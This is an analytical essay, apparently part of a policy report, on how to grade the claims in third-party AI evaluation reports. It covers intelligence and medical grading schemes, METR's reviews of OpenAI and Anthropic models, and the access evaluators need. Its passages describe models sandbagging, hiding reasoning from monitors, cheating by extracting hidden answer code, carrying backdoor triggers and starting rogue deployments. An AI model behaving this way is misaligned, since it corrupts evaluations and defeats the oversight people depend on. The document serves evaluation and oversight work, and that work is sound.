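Suppose Model M's developer publishes a score of 72% on a public benchmark of 200 chemistry questions. An outside evaluator runs the same questions through the developer's API, and the model answers 143 (71.5%) correctly. The NATO, ODNI and GRADE schemes were not designed for AI benchmarks, so applying them to this score is an illustration rather than established practice.

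Under the NATO code, the evaluator would first rate the developer with a letter. A developer whose earlier scores had mostly held up might get a B, and one whose scores nobody had ever tested might get an F. The evaluator would then rate the claim with a number, which depends on the exact claim. "This endpoint scores about 72% on these questions" could get a 1, because the evaluator recorded its own result. "The checkpoint in the system card scores about 72%" could get no better than a 2, because the evaluator's result came from the developer's server and so isn't independent evidence of which checkpoint answered. The code has no rating for whether 200 questions are a good test of chemistry.

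Directive 203 would lead to a paragraph rather than a code:

"The developer published a score of 72%, and we obtained 71.5% through its API. We assume that the API serves the checkpoint described in the system card. If it does not, our result is not evidence about that checkpoint. Model M will very likely score between 65% and 78% on similar questions. We have moderate confidence in that estimate because we could not check whether these questions were in the model's training data."

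A busy official can find the weak point in the paragraph's third sentence. But the paragraph is harder to compare with forty others than a letter grade would be, and it doesn't rank the finding.

GRADE doesn't fit the score itself well, because 72% is a count rather than the effect of a treatment. It works better for the broader claim that Model M can do chemistry. The evaluator might lower the rating for indirectness, because exam questions aren't laboratory work, and for risk of bias, because the questions may have been in the training data. The range of 65% to 78% could count as imprecision. The developer may also have run ten benchmarks and published the best one, which would resemble publication bias. The evaluator would have no reason to lower the rating for inconsistency, because the two scores match.

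GRADE has no starting level for evidence from APIs or developer documents, because it sets starting levels only for trials and observational studies. If the evaluator started at high and subtracted one level each for indirectness and risk of bias, the claim would be rated low. A colleague who also subtracted a level for imprecision would rate it very low.

The rerun alone would not amount to an AAL-1 audit, which includes several checkpoints, a review of documents and interviews with key staff. If it were part of one, readers would learn that the auditors had relied heavily on the company's statements, but not which statements the 72% depends on. AAL-2 auditors would check this score more thoroughly by repeating a sample of the developer's tests to confirm that it ran them as described, and by comparing statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models.

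### One grade can merge separate doubts

A rating of "low" could mean that the evaluator asked too few questions or the wrong kind. Asking 2,000 similar questions instead of 200 would cut the standard error from about 3.2 percentage points to 1.0, which would largely fix the first problem, but adding exam questions wouldn't fix the second. An official who sees only "low" can't tell whether to pay for a longer test or a different one.

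The NATO code uses a letter for a source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, but its users often merge the two. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. For each of 100 pairs of reports with different ratings, they chose the report more likely to be true. They also gave probabilities for individual ratings and combinations. Only about a quarter of them treated reliability and accuracy (the Army's name for credibility) as independent. The others expected a report with a good letter to have a good number. The number also affected how likely they thought a report was to be true much more than the letter did.

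Samet suggested replacing both scales with one figure, the probability that the report is true, based on all available information. This makes sense for a commander who has to act on the report as it stands. It is less suitable for AI evaluation, where an official can often delay a decision, request another test or ask the developer for more access. To choose between these options, the official has to know where the doubt comes from.

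Even separate ratings for the source and the information may not produce a single order, because which grade is better can depend on whether the reader wants to know about accuracy or trustworthiness. Kelly and colleagues showed combinations of letters and numbers to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 people without intelligence training. The analysts thought E1 (an unreliable source with confirmed information) was more likely to be accurate than A5 (a reliable source with improbable information), but they considered A5 more trustworthy. The untrained group also found A5 more trustworthy but showed no clear preference on accuracy.

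Adding up marks creates the same problem. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, a critique of the rubric based on Directive 203, van Gelder (2019) asks whether raters should calculate an overall score at all. The rubric has one criterion for assumptions and another for visuals, so attractive charts could make up for a hidden crucial assumption in the total. An AI evaluator can avoid this, as GRADE reviewers do, by grading claims separately and printing the main reason beside each grade (for example, "Low: exam questions only").

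### Grades drift towards a comfortable middle

Samet describes a 1968 study of an Army field exercise in which B2 made up 74% of all ratings, and the six matched pairs, from A1 to F6, made up 87%. If three-quarters of reports get the same grade, a reader learns little from it. Most of the exercise's sources may really have been usually reliable and probably right. But B2 is also a safe choice for the officer, who can use it to show approval without vouching that the report is true.

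AI evaluators have further reasons to be generous. Developers pay some of them and decide whether to give them access to the next model, so an evaluator may worry about losing both if it grades a developer's main claim "unchecked". Payment that doesn't depend on the result would help only partly, because the evaluator may still hope for future work. The AAL designers would therefore prefer a system in which auditors don't rely directly on money from the companies they audit.

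A fixed upper limit on grades would also make them harder to inflate. For example, an evaluator could always give the lowest grade to a claim that rests only on the developer's word, even if the developer has an excellent record. This would sometimes be too harsh, but it would remove the decision that is easiest to influence, and the developer could still earn a better grade by allowing a check.

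A claim can also earn a high grade for method and still be false. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, discusses three tests that agencies have used: whether the analysis met the standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He finds none of them perfect. AI evaluators could at least compare the first two by recording which graded claims later turn out to be wrong. If claims with the top grade turned out to be wrong as often as the rest, the top grade would not be a sign of accuracy, however carefully the evaluators had followed the rules.

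### How far graders agree

Grades are only comparable if different people would give the same finding the same grade. Marcoci and colleagues tested this for Directive 203 with 15 raters and 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters were humanities graduates who had marked essays before. They trained for two hours, practised on sample reports until they seemed to agree on how to apply the rubric, and then rated all 64 reports separately over four days. The researchers used eight criteria, leaving out one that requires knowledge of earlier analyses.

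The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares real differences between reports with all the variation in the scores:

ICC = variation between reports / (variation between reports + variation from raters and chance)

An ICC of 1 would mean that every rater gave a report the same score. For a single rater it was 0.37, which Marcoci and colleagues class as poor. Nearly two-thirds of the variation in one person's scores therefore came from the rater or from chance, rather than from the reports. Averaging several raters cancels out some of this:

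ICC for k raters ≈ k × 0.37 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.37)

The formula gives about 0.64 for three raters. The measured value was 0.61, just inside the range the researchers call good, and it reached 0.90 for all 15 raters. The researchers recommend at least three raters for each report.

Dropping one confusing criterion, on visual information, helped almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Three raters reached 0.76 without it, while six raters using the full rubric reached 0.77. Designers of a grading scheme should therefore test each criterion and remove the ones that people interpret differently.

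These results probably don't carry over exactly to AI evaluation. The raters weren't intelligence analysts, and each invented problem came with all the information needed to solve it. Marcoci and colleagues expect real problems to be harder. They also measured how well raters agreed on the quality of whole reports, which is a different task from grading one claim.

Studies of the NATO code found similar problems. Samet found that each officer was fairly consistent about what probability a rating meant, but that officers differed widely from one another. His sample may make the code look better than it was, because he excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions, on the grounds that their answers were incoherent. In another Army study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors on reliability ratings about 15% of the time and on accuracy ratings about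 49% of the time. A flow chart of simple questions didn't improve their ratings.

There seem to be no agreement studies for AI evaluation claims and, as of October 2026, no published scheme for grading the individual claims in an AI evaluation report. One of the closest is a rubric from Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. It rates how well an organisation built an AI system and how good the results were, but not the claims made about the system. The researchers tried their process on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The experts' positive response suggests that people in the field would find such a rubric usable.

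### Grade the check rather than the impression

Evaluators who want grades now could choose a scale that requires as little judgement as possible. Instead of asking how convincing a claim is, a grader would ask what checks an outsider ran and what they could have revealed. An untested version for Model M might have three grades:

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | An outsider ran a check that would have exposed a false claim | This endpoint scored about 72% on these questions on this date |
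| Partly checked | An outsider ran a check that would have exposed some false versions of the claim | The endpoint serves the checkpoint in the system card |
| Unchecked | The claim rests on someone's word or on an untested premise | The developer has one chemistry filter and no others |

The second example gets the middle grade because a rerun would have exposed a much weaker substitute, but not a slightly older checkpoint. An inferred claim would get the grade of its weakest premise, so "Model M can do chemistry" would be unchecked until someone tested whether exam scores predict performance on other chemistry tasks.

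Unlike the four source labels, this scale ranks developer-stated claims that have survived a partial check above those that nobody has tested. It doesn't cover how much a claim matters or how precise the estimate is, so the evaluator still has to report the error bar and the conditions. Graders could also disagree about which false versions of a claim a check would have exposed, particularly in the middle grade.

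An evaluator could measure how often graders disagree by having three people independently grade the same fifty claims, and could publish their grades alongside the report. The grading might take each person a day. If the middle grade caused most of the disagreement, the evaluator could rewrite the rule for that grade, or drop the grade and keep the other two.

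## Use developers' statements as named, unverified assumptions

If an evaluator grades every claim by what an outsider has checked, some of the "unchecked" claims will be ones the conclusion depends on. Suppose Model M's developer had trained it to do badly on chemistry tests while leaving its knowledge intact. The model would still score 72%, and its transcripts might look ordinary. Only the developer knows what it trained the model to do, so any description of Model M's real chemistry ability has to assume that this didn't happen.

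When a conclusion depends on a supposition, an evaluator does better to ask the developer, report the answer as an assumption and state that nobody has checked it. ODNI asks nearly the same of intelligence analysts when an assumption fills an important gap. If the evaluator left the supposition out, the conclusion would still depend on it, but readers couldn't tell. Refusing to draw any conclusion would avoid error but give officials nothing to act on.

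Printing a developer's statement as an assumption also lets other people contradict it. A former employee or a later evaluator with more access can show that the specific statement was false, and the developer can't easily deny having made it.

### From a private checklist to a printed table

METR, the nonprofit whose earlier reports disclosed little about access, took this approach with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about the model. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

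Readers could not judge the answers for themselves. Sato, who works at METR, said in a forum comment that the redactions covered details and specific language from the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. But the exact wording of an assurance matters, because "we did not train the model to hide its reasoning" is a stronger claim than "we did not directly train it to".

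METR published much more in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. If trends held, it thought another six months of development was unlikely to produce AI that could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or acquire resources and evade shutdown on its own. It listed five assumptions beside OpenAI's assertions, and wrote underneath that it had not independently verified the statements and was assuming they were true.

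The first two columns below summarise METR's table. The third adds the conclusion that depends on each assumption.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion | What loses its support if this is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities or put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The test results as a measure of ability, and the search for deliberate underperformance |
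| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering | Its capabilities fit the trend in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think the reasoning is harder to monitor | The view that the model could not mislead METR without leaving evidence |
| METR's results fit what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence directly contradicts them, and OpenAI shared any tool or technique known to improve performance drastically | The claim that METR did not greatly underestimate the model |
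| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and keeps some human oversight of security-critical functions | Confidence in evidence that OpenAI gathered itself |
| The assumptions behind METR's 20-hour upper bound are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | The six-month forecast |

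### What the five rows support

METR's main measurement is a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If OpenAI had suppressed the model's capabilities, the estimate would still describe its performance in the test but would understate what it could do.

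METR looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts with a readable chain of thought. Reviewers read 30 themselves. A monitor based on GPT-5 screened the other 51 and flagged seven, all false alarms. The same monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples. But the search assumes, and can't test, that OpenAI didn't train the model to keep plans to underperform out of its chain of thought. If OpenAI had, the transcripts would look clean whether or not the model was deliberately underperforming. The word "direct" in OpenAI's assertion also leaves room for indirect pressure, for example if training on final answers changed how the model reasons.

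In the second row, METR's summary of the assertion about monitoring refers to GPT-5's reasoning, but the assumption is about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The models may be similar enough for this not to matter, but the assertion, read literally, doesn't cover the model METR tested.

OpenAI's statement that it knows of no contradictory evidence would be true even if nobody there had looked hard. Its statement about undisclosed tools is more specific, and the forecast is sensitive to it. METR extrapolated past growth to a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 and argued that most reasonable versions of the calculation stay below 20 hours. If the forecast rises in proportion to the starting value, an undisclosed tool that lengthened the model's time horizon by half would raise the worst case to about 20 hours. METR checked part of this assumption by trying OpenAI's Codex harness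 and one other alternative, and both seemed to do worse than METR's usual harness.

If the fourth assertion were false, METR's own test runs would probably still be valid, because METR ran them in its own harness. The benchmark scores and answers that OpenAI supplied would be less reliable, since the model might have had a chance to interfere with them. "Some human oversight" is also vague enough that one engineer approving hundreds of changes a day might satisfy it.

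Readers don't know the content of the fifth assertion, so they can't tell what would make it false. The forecast includes a number to account for the time OpenAI may have had a similarly capable model internally before release. Before OpenAI told it anything, METR set this number at 60 days. It later received confidential information that allowed a more confident determination. It is mildly reassuring that OpenAI didn't supply the original figure, but the accurate label is still "developer-stated, content withheld".

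A reader might give each of the five assumptions a 95% chance of being true. If they were independent, all five would hold with a probability of

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The same company answered all five questions, so the answers probably tend to be true or false together, and the chance that all five are true would be between 77% and 95%. For the same reason, if one answer turned out to be false, readers should trust the other four less.

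### GPT-5.6 Sol, claim by claim

In June 2026, METR published a shorter post on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had provided API access to the final checkpoint, to a "railfree" version and to the raw chain of thought, along with updated answers to a questionnaire. METR listed these answers among the things it received but did not print them beside its assumptions, as it had in November. A reader has to add the labels:

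| Claim | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR tested the final checkpoint | Developer-stated | OpenAI identified the model behind the API |
| The model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours | Inferred | Outputs that METR observed, scored under its rule on cheating |
| The model scored at certain levels on other benchmarks | Developer-stated | Scores that OpenAI shared |
| OpenAI did not train against the chain of thought | Developer-stated | OpenAI's account of its training |
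| The model cheats and conceals misbehaviour | Partly observed, partly developer-stated | METR's tests and incidents that OpenAI reported |
| The model does not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement | Inferred | Mainly the scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend |

The time horizon looks like the most directly observed item in the table, because METR ran the tests itself. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts, and it published the results of three decisions:

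| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The same outputs therefore give answers that differ at least 24-fold. This is possible because METR doesn't read a time horizon directly off a transcript. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, which in simplified form is

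log-odds of success = a − b × ln(task length)

The model has an even chance of success where the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is e^(a/b), where a describes how well the model does overall and b describes how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. Adding 1 to a makes the horizon 2.7 times as long if b is 1, and 7.4 times as long if b is 0.5. Counting cheating on long tasks as success tends to raise the curve where it was lowest and flatten it, so a few such attempts can change the estimate a lot.

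The effect was much smaller for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers judged 14 of them to be real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures reduced METR's estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

METR's standard rule suits the question of whether a model can do the work as instructed. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which may be the ones the model was least able to complete without cheating, so this rule is less neutral than it sounds. Counting those attempts as successes mixes the ability to write software with the ability to find a hidden answer. An evaluator can reasonably choose any of these rules if readers can see the choice. METR showed all three results and described none of them as robust. METR observed the model's actions through the interface, but the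 time horizon also depends on how those actions are scored, so a report that says "The time horizon is 11.3 hours" needs to include the scoring rule in the same sentence.

The conclusion about the Critical threshold also depends on OpenAI's scores. METR did not consider its own time horizons robust, so it relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The trend can suggest how a typical new model will perform but can't show that this model is typical, so most of the evidence about this particular model comes from OpenAI's scores. Even if developers' scores are usually reliable, an accurate conclusion here would begin, "Assuming that the scores OpenAI gave us are correct".

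The statement about the chain of thought would benefit from similar wording. METR includes "Refraining from training against the chain of thought" in a list of good safety practices at OpenAI, so it reads like an established fact. METR could read the raw chain of thought, but the text doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model, whether it is clean or revealing.

### Who could change the text

Developers can also influence a report before it is published. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. In both posts, METR described an informal understanding that the review was for confidential information, and wrote that the review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone. OpenAI still had the legal right to block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat either evaluation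 as robust formal oversight.

Between those two posts, METR carried out a larger project on better terms, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

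None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, and it left out some supporting details without marking them.

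Companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. Four companies took part, but readers can't tell whether a fifth left after seeing an unfavourable draft, so publication bias is possible. The option to withdraw silently may have persuaded cautious companies to join a pilot. A later report could keep some of that benefit by stating how many companies started and how many finished, without naming those that left.

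METR was unusually open about pressures that would not appear in a contract. It stood by its conclusions but wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected which redactions it challenged. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Little of this pressure is financial. METR runs on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses significant amounts of their free tokens. It also needs access to the next model, which donors can't provide.

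In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had received access from Anthropic, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. An evaluator given access by a company can therefore disagree with it publicly, but one review can't show how many milder criticisms were not published.

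Readers can trust a redaction statement more if the evaluator saw what the developer removed, because an evaluator who sees only the public version can't judge the redacted content. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare them. METR (2026) also received an unredacted version of Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the versions of February 11 and March 3 separately, and promised an update if the public text changed in ways that affected its opinions.

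### More access, less evidence in public

METR's arrangement for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was closer to those for the two OpenAI models. METR had API access for 10 business days, half the minimum that the AEF-1 standard describes as often needed, and used five tasks to test capabilities (METR, 2026). Under an unpaid agreement, it drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

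METR had also changed the question to whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. An outsider with API access can gather evidence about what the model can do, but can't observe how much faster Anthropic's research has become.

METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the executive summary of the same system card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". "Consistent with" is a weak claim, but a hurried reader could easily think it means that external testers had confirmed the company's measurements.

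Six weeks later, on November 5, METR published a much closer look, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This second exercise ran from August to October 2026, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

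METR's conclusions were less favorable to Anthropic than September's summary had been. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's September statement could still have been true. If the overall rate doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to a little over 1.5 times, which is below Anthropic's twofold mark. But the margin is small, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" already seemed to have been crossed. An evaluator who had used the September statement as an assumption would have needed to revisit it by November.

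METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It did so, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

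Reports should also name the source for any terms of publication they describe. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in October that it could not veto METR's findings and could require only "narrowly defined redactions", which METR could publicly question. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's post. The two descriptions may refer to different agreements or different stages of the talks, but a reader who saw only the first would expect to see more of the evidence. Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. For example, SecureBio, which is in the first of Anthropic's three planned tiers of access, needs approval to publish.

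None of the four labels fully describes a finding that METR checked inside Anthropic using evidence it could not then show. METR may have directly verified the finding, but readers have only METR's word. Labelling it "directly verified, evidence withheld" would make clear that they are trusting METR. The finding deserves more weight than a developer's unchecked statement, because METR had seen the evidence and had less reason to favour Anthropic, but nobody outside the two organisations can repeat the check.

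### What gives a statement weight

Financial auditors have long had to rely on statements from the companies they examine. Before signing an opinion, an auditor obtains a letter in which management confirms, among other things, that it has supplied all the relevant information. Under International Standard on Auditing 580, the letter is necessary evidence but not sufficient on its own for any of the matters it covers. If management refuses to give the central confirmations, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

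An auditor can also read the ledgers and ask a bank to confirm a balance. An AI evaluator with only an API often has no comparable way to check the developer's statement, so more of the conclusion depends on it. The evaluator therefore has reason to be stricter than an auditor about how to record that statement.

The auditing standard requires the letter to be dated as close as practicable to the auditor's report, and never after it. Dates also mattered in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR received OpenAI's answers to the most critical questions on November 10, 2025. On November 11, OpenAI told METR which checkpoint was final. On November 12, it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. OpenAI's answers may have applied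 to the repaired version too, but OpenAI gave them before METR knew which checkpoint was final. METR printed the timeline in an appendix, but a date beside each assertion would have made this easier to spot.

A statement also deserves more weight if whoever makes it would be penalized for lying. In the United States, a federal rule prohibits directors and officers of listed companies from making materially false or misleading statements to their auditors. No similarly specific rule covers most AI developers' answers to evaluators, although a contract could provide some protection.

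California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives partial legal protection against false developer statements. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

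The law took effect after METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and before its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its prohibition isn't limited to published documents, so it could plausibly cover a claim in the post's questionnaire. But a court would have to decide whether "we did not train against the chain of thought" is a statement about managing catastrophic risk. A statement about a chemistry benchmark's training cutoff would be further from that subject. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

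Legal penalties discourage deliberate lies more than honest mistakes. An engineer who believes that the training data exclude a benchmark may have missed a copy of it, and the good-faith exemption would probably apply. The claim therefore keeps the label "developer-stated", though the evaluator can mention the law as a reason to find it more believable.

### An assumption that a reader can use

Evaluators can put most of this into a short entry for each assumption. For Model M, it might read:

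"We assume that Model M's training cutoff of January 2026 covers every stage of training. The developer's head of training confirmed this by email on May 6, 2026, for the checkpoint in the system card. We have not verified it. If it is false, the model may have seen our questions. Its score of 72% would still be correct, but it would not show that the model can solve new questions."

Readers can use the job title to judge whether the person was in a position to know, and the date and checkpoint to judge whether the answer is out of date. The last two sentences separate the conclusions that depend on the answer from those that would hold even if it were wrong. If the developer had declined to answer, the evaluator could print the question and note the refusal.

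A long list of such entries would make the important ones hard to find. METR kept its table to five rows, and an evaluator could include only assumptions that, if false, would change a main conclusion, and put the rest in an appendix. The conclusion itself also has to state the assumption, because officials and journalists will quote that sentence without the table. The original claim could become "If the developer's stated cutoff covers all of its training, Model M solved 72% of these chemistry problems without having seen them."

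## Give evaluators deeper access where an API cannot settle the claim

Labeling weak evidence accurately does not make it stronger. If ten evaluators each asked Model M's developer about the training cutoff, dated the answer and reported it as an assumption, someone who read all ten reports would know no more about the training data than someone who read one.

People who press for deeper access therefore want developers to let outsiders check the claims that matter most. Until then, they want evaluators to state which conclusions their access cannot support. For Model M, the evaluators could write: "We had only the public API. With that access we could not have found out whether our questions were in the training data, how far more training would raise the score, or which weights produced the answers." An official can learn more from "could not have found out" than from "did not verify",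 namely that paying for another test through the same API would waste money.

### Why outputs alone are not enough

In 2024, Stephen Casper and co-authors argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Casper also co-wrote *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which draws heavily on the 2024 paper. It extends the earlier argument and is not an independent test of it.

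One argument for deeper access is that evaluators cannot try enough inputs to find every hidden behaviour. A model can have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion (50,000³) possible sequences, so an evaluator who tried a million a day would need more than 340,000 years to try them all. Evaluators search more cleverly than this, but black-box methods have still proved unreliable at finding backdoors. With white-box access, an evaluator can guide the search using gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the output.

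Ordinary prompts can also leave abilities hidden. Suppose an evaluator trains Model M on 500 other chemistry problems and its score rises from 72% to 84%. Anyone who can do the same training could reach at least that score, which matters most when customers can download the model or train it further through the API. The evaluator still has to determine whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. Training a weaker model on the same problems and comparing the gains would help.

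Even partial access can make an ordinary score more precise. On one multiple-choice question, Model M might pick the right option in 70% of attempts, so the result of a single attempt is partly luck. An evaluator who can see the probability of each option can record 0.7 instead of "right" or "wrong". If p is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly and p̄ is the average across questions, the variance of a single answer is

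p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p)

At 72%, the left side is about 0.20. If luck (the last term) accounts for half of that, reading the probabilities cuts the standard error on 200 questions from 3.2 percentage points to about 2.2. Doubling the number of questions would have the same effect. Most of this gain may disappear when a model reasons at length before answering, because the final probabilities then depend on the particular reasoning it wrote.

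The evidence for full white-box access was thinner in January 2026. Researchers had used it on openly downloadable models to expose harmful behaviours and possible deliberate underperformance, but no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, which a company keeps on its own servers. The case for using it on closed models was a reasonable extrapolation from the work on open ones.

### What AL1, AL2 and AL3 include

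In January 2026, Casper and his co-authors proposed three access levels, separate from the AI Assurance Levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | API access before release, several checkpoints, a version without safety training, raw chain of thought, filters that evaluators can switch off | Training on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, the filters' responses | All internal activity and gradients, training towards any objective, the filters themselves |
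| Training data | Excluded sources, hazardous topics included, subjects of later training | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer selected them |
| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
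| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

The public API in the Model M examples falls below AL1. SecureBio had access to Astra for four business days and METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten, both too short to meet AL1.

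Some items in the table let an evaluator run a check, while others only give the evaluator more to read. A developer's assertion about its internal tests at AL1 is developer-stated, and so is a detailed description of those tests at AL2. Full transcripts are more useful because the evaluator can recount the score. Readers therefore can't tell from "AL2" alone what the evaluator could check, especially as a company may offer AL3 access to its model but AL1 information about its data.

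The advice on when each access level suffices depends on knowing how much more capable a new model is, and early on that knowledge comes mostly from the developer. A company that underestimates its model could then grant too little access for anyone to discover the mistake. Setting the level by a measure the developer had to disclose, such as the computing power used in training, would partly avoid this problem. Making AL2 the default would also be safer, and the researchers believe it is already feasible for frontier companies.

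### What "appropriate" means in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI developers can sign, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also covers system prompts, training data, test sets and past results, where these suit the risk and the testing method.

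The Code has three standards for what counts as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Casper and his co-authors match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They treat AL1 as the minimum for frontier models, but this is their interpretation. They include versions with few safeguards and raw chains of thought in AL1 because Measure 3.5 of the Code requires these for monitoring after release, and they argue that giving them to evaluators before release would be about as risky. A company could accept the monitoring requirement but dispute that it must also give evaluators this access before release. They also warn that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" isn't necessarily enough to comply with the Code.

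Practice has often fallen well short of this reading. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and as of January 2026 no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 includes. Readers can check a factual statement such as "we had 20 business days, the raw chain of thought and no training data" against the Code themselves, whereas "we had the access that the EU Code requires" is a legal opinion.

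Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's transparency and safety-framework section.

### Which access could verify which claim

The levels are more useful when an evaluator starts from the claim. The matches below are inferences from what each level includes, not ratings published by the designers of the levels.

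| Claim about Model M | Least access that could verify it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint scored 72% on these questions on this date | Public API | Which checkpoint answered |
| The chemistry filter did not lower the score | AL1, by switching the filter off | Other filters that the developer has not disclosed |
| The test questions were not in the training data | A search of all the training data, which goes beyond AL3's basic list | Reworded copies, and whether the searched data were complete |
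| Further training could not raise the score above 85% | None can prove it, but AL2 allows serious attempts to refute it | Better training methods |
| The endpoint runs the weights described in the system card | A comparison of the weights on the live servers with those the developer tested, which no level includes | Whether the developer changes them tomorrow |
| The developer never trained against the chain of thought | Training code and records inside the company | Training runs missing from the records |

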